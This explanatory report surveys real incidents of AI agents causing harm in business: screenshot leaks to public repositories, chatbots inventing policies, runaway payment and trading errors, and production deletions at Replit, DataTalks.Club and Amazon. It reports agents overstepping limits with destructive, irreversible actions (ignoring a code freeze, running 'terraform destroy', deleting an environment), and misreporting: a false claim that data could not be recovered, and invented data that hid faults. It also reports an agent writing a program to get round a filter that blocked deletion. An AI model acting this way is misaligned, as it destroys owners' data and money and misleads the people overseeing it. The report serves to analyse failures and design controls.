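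At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the leaked screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) also reports that a financial firm exposed the console it uses to move money, including a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the upload method within a week as a "skill", a set of instructions that agents reuse. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of features that were months from release.

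These pictures were already public by the time people were supposed to look at them. A reviewer checking the colour of a header has little reason to check the web address the picture comes from.

Glow reproduced the leak in its own lab with Claude Code and a copy of the game Minesweeper. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the incident for ROGUE-AI, found no leak in three runs with Codex and three with Claude Code. They used different models from Glow's, and six runs are too few to be conclusive. An agent that leaked pictures in 30% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of leaking none in six.

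Glow also sells security software, and it has not published how it found or counted the images or said whether outsiders took any, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026). The mechanism is convincing, but Glow is the only source for the totals.

On 1 September, eight days before Glow began contacting the companies, GitHub added a way to attach pictures from the command line. This removes the original reason for the workaround on GitHub's main service, but not on the version that companies run on their own servers. An agent with the old method saved as a skill may still use it.

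In a smaller leak in March, an AI tool put 880 files of a French consultant's notes, including client information, into a public repository, where they stayed for about 48 hours. CybelAngel, which looks for such leaks on behalf of its customers, describes the incident in *How an AI Tool Pushed Client Strategy Notes to GitHub*.

### Customer answers are published too

When a company's bot answers a customer, the company is publishing a statement in its own name, even though each answer usually has only one reader. The customer will probably act on the answer, and the bot may give the same one to everyone who asks. Nobody reads the answers before they go out, because customers expect them at once.

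After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02 in damages and fees, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission". Business Law Today explains that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. Under the ruling, Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

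The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care over a statement that someone relies on. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Courts don't have to follow it, because it came from a small-claims tribunal. The sum was small, but only one customer had claimed. If a thousand customers had each lost C$650 by relying on the same answer, the airline could have owed C$650,000.

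The code editor Cursor lost customers over a similar mistake in April 2025. Users were logged out when they switched between devices, and some wrote to customer support. A bot that signed itself "Sam" replied that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, but there was no such policy. Co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed a fault in how the program handled logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

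Fortune reports that by the time Truell posted the correction, users had spread the invented policy on Reddit and Hacker News, and some had reported cancelling their subscriptions. Each email had gone to one person, but customers have reason to share a reply that appears to announce a new rule. The bot's false explanation for a real fault could also have kept users from reporting the fault.

ROGUE-AI includes four replications of incidents in which an agent stated false facts that someone relied on. Of the five current models tested, GPT-5.6-sol repeated the mistake in 19% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%, while the other three never did. Four replications are weak evidence for choosing a help desk model.

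### Rulings since Air Canada

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves, but the court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, as Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports. Google planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

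In January, China's Hangzhou Internet Court had reached a different result. A user asked an AI app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The app insisted that the address was right, promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. The user sued and lost, and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI can't act as the company's representative, so its promise doesn't bind the company. Companies must clearly warn users that answers may be wrong and take reasonable measures to make them accurate, but they don't have to guarantee accuracy, according to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*.

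These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Hangzhou plaintiff had used a general-purpose app and could have heeded a warning. The Munich publishers weren't users, and a warning to searchers would not have undone the damage to their reputations. Moffatt was a user, but he had asked an airline about its own fares, which it could be expected to know. A firm whose agent answers questions about the firm's own prices and policies is in much the same position as Air Canada.

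*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the case that the security specialist Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make for a general legal rule. They argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, so that party should be as responsible for the agent as it would be for a human writer. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warned firms about false AI output in its 2026 oversight report and told them to develop procedures for agents that act beyond what the user intended. Since May 2025, companies have been able to buy insurance through Lloyd's of London against claims from customers or others harmed by a faulty AI product.

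### When one agent's text becomes another's source

Suppose the invoice firm's blog agent invents the claim that 40% of small firms wait more than 60 days for payment. A trade website's agent finds the article and repeats the figure. When the first agent later updates its article, it searches for support, finds the trade website and cites it. A reader who tries to confirm the figure then finds two pages that agree.

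None of the cases above completes that circle. The matplotlib case comes closest, because the news coverage added new fabrications to the original ones. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed quotes to Shambaugh he had never written. He guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, but this didn't remove copies on other sites. Creative Collaboration's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* (2026), a repost dated 13 February, carries quotes under his name.

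The false quotes didn't come from the agent's post, so this was a second, separate error about the same event. But agents that share a workspace do copy from each other. AI Village's agents turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement that way, and the screenshot method spread among the software vendor's agents through a saved skill.

### Content that a person did check

If the operator's account is true, nobody read the agent's attack on Shambaugh before it went online. An approval step would have given the operator a chance to stop it. Ars Technica already had journalists and editors who could have stopped the false quotes, which ran under the journalists' names. It needed them to check the quotes against Shambaugh's blog, which would have taken a few minutes.

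Employees also publish things themselves without understanding what they are making public. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items that people had built with AI coding tools, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Many of the builders had no training in software or security, so asking them to approve publication would probably have changed little.

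It's often impossible to tell whether anyone reviewed code before it was published. The security firm GitGuardian found nearly 29 million passwords, keys and other secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. Changes made with AI help leaked secrets at about twice the rate of changes by human developers, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Some developers who used AI may have read the code and missed the secrets, while others may have let the agent publish it unread.

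## Finance: payments, ledgers and trading

The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour worked for a global financial-services provider. Its routine job was to reconcile the company's accounting ledger by comparing records that should match and correcting those that didn't. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports the case, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells how it began.

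### One corrupted record

The agent reached a record with a corrupted null value. A null marks an empty database field, and programs that expect a number or a date often fail on one. The agent called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed. A clerk would probably have set the record aside and told somebody, but the agent kept trying to correct it in what Churchill describes as a recursive loop without limits. Every attempt made more paid calls.

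Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second. A model working one step at a time can hardly keep up that pace, because each answer usually takes several seconds. So each attempt probably set off several calls at once, or started new attempts before the old ones had finished. At the average rate, the first 200 calls would have taken 48 seconds and cost about $670.

When the tool failed, the agent's software could have stopped the loop by setting the record aside for a person and moving on to the next. It could also have given up on that record after three failed attempts. Churchill recommends a ceiling on calls and spending that the software checks before every paid call. An ordinary software test, in which the agent runs on a copy of the ledger containing a corrupted record, might have found the fault. Churchill is right that adversarial testing would not have found it, since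 there was no adversary.

The loop also disrupted live transactions. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, although reconciling a ledger requires only reading it and proposing corrections. Neither Churchill nor Help Net Security explains how the disruption happened, but the agent may have written wrong values or locked records that other programs needed. If a person or a second program had posted the corrections, the agent could not have altered the billing records, though it could still have wasted the $50,000.

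Accountants normally correct a wrong ledger entry by adding another that reverses it, so both stay visible. An agent with direct access to the database can overwrite the original, which somebody then has to restore from a backup. A company can usually repair its own books, but it has much less control over money it has already paid out.

### Why a wrong payment is harder to fix

How long the payer has to react depends on the payment method.

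| Method | When the payment is final | What the payer can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Card | After the dispute period, often about 120 days | Dispute the charge with the card issuer |
| US bank transfer through the ACH network | After several days | Request a reversal within five banking days if the amount or recipient was wrong |
| US instant transfer through FedNow | Within seconds | Ask the recipient to return it |
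| Cryptocurrency | Once the network confirms it, from seconds to about an hour | Ask the recipient to return it |

Even the slower methods offer limited protection. An ACH reversal can fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money, and a card dispute may fail if the seller delivered what the agent ordered.

The damage also grows with the amount. Say the joinery has paid its $4,200 invoice twice, and the firm's agent has to refund one of the payments. Many payment programs take amounts in cents, so $4,200 is entered as 420000. If the agent enters that figure in a program that expects dollars, it requests a refund of $420,000. The payment may bounce if the firm doesn't have the money, but it would go through if the firm does.

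An error rate that would be excellent for emails can be terrible for payments. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds of $4,200 each and pays 100 times the correct amount on just one, it overpays by $415,800, almost 10% of the total it was supposed to send.

A bank may not notice anything unusual about an AI agent's mistaken transfer. Fraud checks look for signs such as an unfamiliar device or a stolen password, but the agent uses the firm's own computer and a valid credential. Under the commercial code that US states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith, and the bank has no duty to detect an agent's error such as a misread decimal point.

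### The $441,000 gift

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash told it to make no mistakes on its way to becoming a millionaire. Strangers then created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke) in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

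The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this memecoin and sent it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts. One user asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the Solana network's main currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent its entire holding of the memecoin, worth about $441,000 at the market price.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's owner, pashpashpash, explains that the agent crashed because its record contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model company rejected every request that included it. Compacting the record couldn't help because that also requires a working call to the model. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

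The agent relearned from those conversations its habit of giving coins away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth for the man with the sick uncle and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million for the coins it had just bought and sent them all. Checking the balance before the purchase as well, or reading the record of the purchase, would have shown how many coins it had just bought.

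Others blame a unit error. ChainCatcher reports that the agent tried to send 52,439 coins but sent 52,439,283, about a thousand times as many. This mistake would be easy to make on Solana, which counts SOL to nine decimal places and many other coins to six. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt the incident for ROGUE-AI, also describe it as an amount in the wrong unit. The OECD's machine-written summary, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), says the agent misinterpreted the request.

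Pash's explanation fits the facts best. The agent sent exactly what was in its wallet, and a thousandfold error would have matched that amount only by coincidence. Such an error would also mean that the agent intended to send 52,439 coins. At the price implied by the $441,000, those would have been worth $441, well above the $320 the man had asked for. The lost memory is enough by itself to explain the transfer, although ChainCatcher presents the two explanations as separate failures that both contributed.

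This matters for the replication, which tested for the unit mistake. None of the five current models made it in the main runs, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't make it in 60 further sessions. Only Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much weaker model, repeated it. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make this mistake. They may be right about units, but the replication provides little evidence about how an agent acts when it has forgotten what it owns. Sixty sessions without the mistake are also compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, which would be too high for a finance department's payments.

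The size of the loss is uncertain too. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the coins within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of their supposed value, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The publicity then brought the agent trading fees, and its wallet soon held more than $300,000. A company that sent a supplier's payment to a stranger couldn't expect to recover the money that way. Some traders wondered whether the incident was a stunt.

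Payments and trading account for only 10 of the 199 incidents from which ROGUE-AI chose its replications. In four of these, the agent took a serious step that a human procedure would have limited or required someone to confirm. In another four, it followed instructions from an untrusted source, a failure that attackers usually cause. Wang and colleagues found these incidents in public reports, so the number may be low partly because companies don't disclose wrong payments.

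### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading firms had this problem long before language models. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American stock broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. That is roughly $10 million a minute, about 12,000 times the accounting agent's rate of spending. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described what happened in a 2013 order.

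Knight was adding a new function to the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The program ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. That server still had old code, unused since 2003, and the new function reused the switch that had once turned the old code on. When the market opened, the old code began splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them out.

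The code should have stopped each time it had bought or sold the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed shares, and it hadn't retested the old code. The server sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares. The program followed fixed instructions, whereas an agent chooses its next step, but both kept going because they received no signal that the job was done.

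Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff then made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, so new orders triggered the old code there as well. When a business runs agents, the person on duty likewise needs to know how to stop everything before trying to find the fault.

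### What a broker has to check before an order

The SEC had already adopted a rule against such failures in 2010, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- its price or size is out of line, or it looks like a duplicate
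- it would break a rule that applies before the trade, or involves a security that the customer or broker may not trade
- it comes from someone without permission to use the system

The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen them to get an order through. Supervisory staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, and the broker must review the controls every year.

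Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was much smaller than the trading loss, which the rule had not prevented.

The list is useful because it combines limits on single orders with limits on the total. A maximum of $500 per transfer would have stopped the memecoin gift but not the accounting agent's calls, which cost a little over $3 each. Only a running total or a check for repeated calls would have caught those. The market access rule doesn't cover customer refunds or cloud bills, but a company can build the same checks into its payment software.

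### What supervisors say about agents

FINRA's oversight report for 2026 is the first to give generative AI its own section (FINRA, 2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without a person's approval, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to trace afterwards.

InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are looking at agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders, with differing amounts of human oversight. FINRA has asked its members for their views, so it hasn't settled on detailed rules for these agents.

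The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once a system can act. FINRA, however, states that the report creates no new legal requirements. These claims can both be true, because a broker already has to supervise its business, and an agent that places orders gives it more to supervise.

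According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), firms should keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people check regularly for errors. Such logs would help a firm find out why an agent placed a bad order, but they wouldn't stop the order. They can also mislead an agent that relies on them. Lobstar Wilde read its old conversations and still got its balance wrong.

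In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models at different firms could take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would make price swings worse. Checking one firm's orders can't detect this, since each order may look reasonable. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover agents and would apply to all the financial institutions it supervises. The authority wants firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and match the controls on each system to how much harm it could do.

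### A purchase under a signed mandate

A bank can see who is making an ordinary card payment, but not what the cardholder asked an agent to buy. Payment companies are trying to add this information with mandates, which are digital records of the buyer's instructions. The buyer signs a mandate with a cryptographic key, so any later change to the text invalidates the signature. Google published one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies.

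Take an office manager who wants an agent to reorder printer toner overnight. In the scheme's original version, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The manager approves an intent mandate and signs it on a phone. It allows two cartridges of a named model from either of two shops, for at most $180 including delivery, before the end of the month.
2. The agent finds the cartridges at one of the shops for $82 each, plus $9 for delivery. The shop signs the contents and the total of $173, so it can't raise the price afterwards.
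3. The agent submits the cart with the intent mandate, because the manager is asleep. If the manager had been present, the scheme would have asked for a second signature on the exact cart.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and that the buyer wasn't present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for further proof.

If the agent had put twenty cartridges in the cart, the total would have been far above $180, and a program comparing the cart with the mandate could have refused it. Chen found that agents often broke a $100 purchase limit after compaction, when the summary of their context left it out. A signed mandate is stored outside the agent's context, so the shop still has the limit even if the agent loses it.

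This protection depends on somebody comparing the two, and on limits that a program can check. A program can check "at most $180", but "good value" leaves the decision to a model again. A per-order limit also doesn't prevent duplicate orders. If the shop's confirmation arrives late and the agent orders again, the second $173 cart also meets a limit of $180 per order. To prevent this, the mandate has to allow only one purchase, or the software has to subtract what the agent has already spent from the limit.

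OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a different arrangement the same month. The agent receives a payment token that works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. This arrangement limits what the agent can spend but records less about what the buyer wanted.

That record matters most in a dispute. If the agent buys from a shop the manager didn't list, the mandate is good evidence that the manager never agreed to the purchase. But if the manager signed for the wrong model of cartridge, the mandate helps the shop.

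## Operations: databases, cloud systems and shops run by agents

If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the company can recover them only if somebody has kept a copy, whereas a shop will probably take back toner that an office manager's agent ordered by mistake.

Software teams usually keep at least two versions of a system. Customers use the live one, also called production, and programmers try things out on a development copy. A change to the live system is an external output because it affects customers the next time they use it, while a change to the copy stays in the workspace.

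Coding agents run tests all day, often with nobody watching, and a routine precaution in a test can delete live data. Suppose a programmer wants to test a change to how the invoice firm's website looks up customers. The test program empties the customer table so that every test starts from the same state, adds three invented customers and looks one of them up. This is harmless on the development copy of the database. But if the settings file contains the address of the live database, the first step deletes every real customer's record, and the test still passes.

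### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building a directory of executives with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software on request. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts. He was delighted at first, even after running up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days.

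Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Companies normally enforce a freeze by having the system refuse changes. On Replit it was only an instruction in the chat, though he gave it eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the deletion then went like this:

1. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin didn't know.
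2. The agent queried the database and got empty results.
3. It ran commands that wiped the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.
4. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore them because it had destroyed every version of the database.
5. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will produce something plausible. The false claim about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and started again. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes, but Replit hadn't given the agent that documentation.

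The Stack is sceptical of the incident, calling "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project and noting that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The stakes were modest, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case with tests that used the live database, current models wiped it in about half the sessions.

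Within days, Replit started automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, improved the restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most useful change, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. The planning mode doesn't really enforce a freeze, as SaaStr observes. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

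Lemkin kept building with agents but changed what he let them access. In SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he describes keeping more than ten years of articles on an ordinary website that the agent couldn't access. When he wrote that, the directory had taken more than 100 hours of work and still hadn't launched.

### A swapped file at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the platform that held two and a half years of student homework for DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, describes the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, and in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

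The tool involved was Terraform, which builds cloud systems from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed in that file, so what it deletes depends on which state file Terraform is using.

Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same set-up as the course platform, which would save him $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it. He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing set-up and proposed to build about a hundred items, when he expected five or six. He noticed and stopped the process, but Terraform had already built some of them because he had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts.

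Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the new duplicates and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. The state file now listed the real course platform. The agent proposed "terraform destroy" as a cleaner option than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent run it. By about eleven at night, the command had deleted the database, the network and the servers.

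An approval step might not have saved him, since he saw the command and agreed with it, not knowing that the list had changed. Terraform normally prints everything it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes", but the agent ran it with automatic approval. A printed list that included the course database would have given him a second chance to notice, much as the hundred items had.

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. But the backups had disappeared along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and a support engineer found a copy that AWS still held but Grigorev couldn't see. AWS took about 24 hours to restore the database, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows.

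He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and gave the new website its own Terraform project. He kept both projects in one AWS account to avoid the extra work for one person, but he thinks a larger team should separate them.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the service. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

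Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. A second person would normally have had to approve a change like this, but the engineers didn't require that approval. There had been at least two outages, which one senior employee described as "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to look up their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The outage would have made a runaway agent's costs harder for customers in that region to notice.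 Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

The two sides also disagree about where a second outage happened. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

A similar argument arose in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that internal documents first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon acknowledges one incident involving an AI tool, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Narrower permissions for the agent would not have prevented that incident, because a person made the change.

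### Agent error and permission error

The December outage happened because Kiro decided to delete the environment and had permissions broad enough to do it. Amazon attributes the outage to "user error" rather than "AI error", but either narrower permissions or a more cautious decision by Kiro would have prevented it. The fact that a person could have made the same mistake by hand shows that the permissions were dangerous, but not that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment.

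Deleting and rebuilding is sensible on a development copy, where it is often quicker than finding the fault, but Kiro and Claude Code each did it on a live system. Grigorev takes the blame for his case, but says that, working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command, as the agent did.

Amazon has also said that it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Settling this would require error rates for comparable changes made with and without agents. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer the permission explanation. The employees were anonymous, and some were unhappy about a target for 80% of developers to use AI every week.

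The permission explanation is more useful to an owner, who can change permissions today but can't retrain the model. It also fits the experiments better, because the choice of model explained far less of the harm in the rebuilt incidents than the set-up did. Grigorev draws the same lesson from a story in which a filter blocked Codex's delete command and Codex wrote a short program that deleted the files anyway. He concludes that an agent shouldn't be able to reach the live database at all.

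### Project Vend

Some agents need access to the live system to do their job. An agent that runs a shop has to order stock, set prices and talk to customers, and any of these can lose money.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, not to let its balance fall below zero, and not to order far more than the roughly 30 of each product it could store. It chose the products, changed prices in the checkout system and dealt with customers on Slack, the company's chat service.

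People checked Claudius's emails to the wholesaler, though the agent had no way to detect this. Anthropic explains that the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails and that Andon Labs played the wholesaler, so an absurd order would have reached the experimenters instead of a supplier. The agent's prices and discounts had no such protection, and it lost money on them.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, and set up a service for advance orders. But it sold goods below cost and gave discounts, according to The Decoder. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy metal blocks, for a fraction of their cost, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

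In the second phase, Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It also got customer-tracking software and a better view of its stock. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare, and The Decoder describes the kiosk as profitable, but the sums were small. At one point the business had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly target, or about 18%, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*, a machine-written summary.

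Claudius also got a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to keep it disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Seymour Cash refused only about one in nine requests for refunds or credit. It may have shared the tendency it was meant to correct in Claudius, which was to please whoever was asking. The two agents also drifted into conversations about "eternal transcendence", a milder version of the endless exchanges between Ash and Flux.

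A third agent, which designed merchandise, did better because it had a clearly separate job. It even made money on tungsten cubes, partly because a person had decided that Andon Labs should buy a laser machine to engrave them.

It's hard to tell which change turned the losses into profits, because Anthropic replaced the model, added tools, opened new locations and kept adjusting the set-up throughout. Better information is a plausible cause of at least part of the improvement, since an agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one.

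### Andon Market

By 2026 Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés open to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Market, a gift and household shop in San Francisco, opened in April. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

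Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need, including the surplus candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Unlike Claudius in the first phase, Luna was running a real shop with real employees. A wrong schedule may send someone to work on their day off, which the agent can't undo.

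Ordering too many candles is easier to recover from than signing a lease the shop can't afford. If a shop sells 20 candles a month and orders 400, it has 20 months' stock. Most of the money is tied up rather than lost, and the shop can recover some of it by cutting the price. A $100,000 budget limits what Luna can spend on stock, but the rent is due for three years even if the agent spends the whole budget in the first year.

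Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The April coverage came too early to show whether the forecast was right, but it does show that people still do a good deal of the work in a store "run by AI". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes staff who greet customers and restock the shelves. These staff could presumably see that candles were accumulating.

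### What came back, and from where

| Case | What the owner could recover | Time | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The deleted records | About a day | Lemkin's time; Replit promised a refund |
| DataTalks.Club | The database, after rebuilding the servers | About 24 hours | 10% more for AWS |
| Kiro | The service | 13 hours | No amount published |
| Project Vend, first phase | Prices, but not goods already sold | Immediate for new sales | Sales below cost |
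| Andon Market | Part of the price of surplus stock | Possibly months | Part of a $100,000 budget |

Lemkin and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they hadn't made and didn't know they could use. Lemkin had no manual backups, and AWS deleted Grigorev's automatic backups along with the database. A backup only helps against an agent if the agent's credentials can't delete it and deleting the original doesn't delete the backup too.

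Grigorev's new routine also tests whether the backup works. AWS still makes a copy at two in the morning. At about three, a small program builds a new database from that copy, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a second program counts the rows in one table. He then keeps the new database switched off until the next night's replaces it, so he pays for storage but not for a running server. He also exports the data to separate storage that keeps earlier versions.

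A restored copy is only as recent as the last backup. The deletion came 21 hours after the last nightly backup, so anything students had handed in since then could have been lost. Restoring a database to a chosen moment loses much less data. Replit offers this for live databases, with seven days of history on the Core plan (*Data recovery*).

Seven days is long enough to notice a deletion, which people see at once, but it may not be long enough to notice wrong data. Before the deletion, Replit's agent had hidden faults by inventing data, and it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. An owner who finds such records weeks later has to work out when they first appeared, and restoring a copy from before then also discards every genuine change made since.

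A similar error went unnoticed for three weeks in one of Lemkin's later apps, a calculator that estimates what a start-up is worth. An agent's rounding mistake put the result off by 37% for deals under $5 million. Founders had already read the wrong estimates by the time the code was corrected.

### Who pays for the damage

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that Replit's refund was voluntary. AWS's reduction of the DN42 bill seems to have been voluntary too. The business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limit their liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer who pays $200 a month could therefore claim at most $2,400 in most cases, however much the lost data was worth.

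Hua and colleagues propose that the company providing an agent deposit money to back specific promises, such as "no destructive action without permission". If the agent's log proves that a promise was broken, the customer receives a fixed payment. In tests, their system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and reported a false violation in 6.7% of cases. Detection rose to 79.8% when the agent's software recorded permissions and actions in a fixed format. Lemkin's code freeze would also have been difficult to enforce this way, because it existed only as chat messages.

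## Limits on spending and where they take effect

A customer can usually recover no more than a year's fees from an AI provider, so it makes sense to limit an agent's spending in advance. Most providers let customers enter a monthly amount, but this can have quite different effects.

The invoice firm might enter $600 as the threshold for an alert, a hard cap or an automatic refill. Once the agent has spent that much, an alert would email the firm, a hard cap would block further requests, and an automatic refill would charge the firm's card again.

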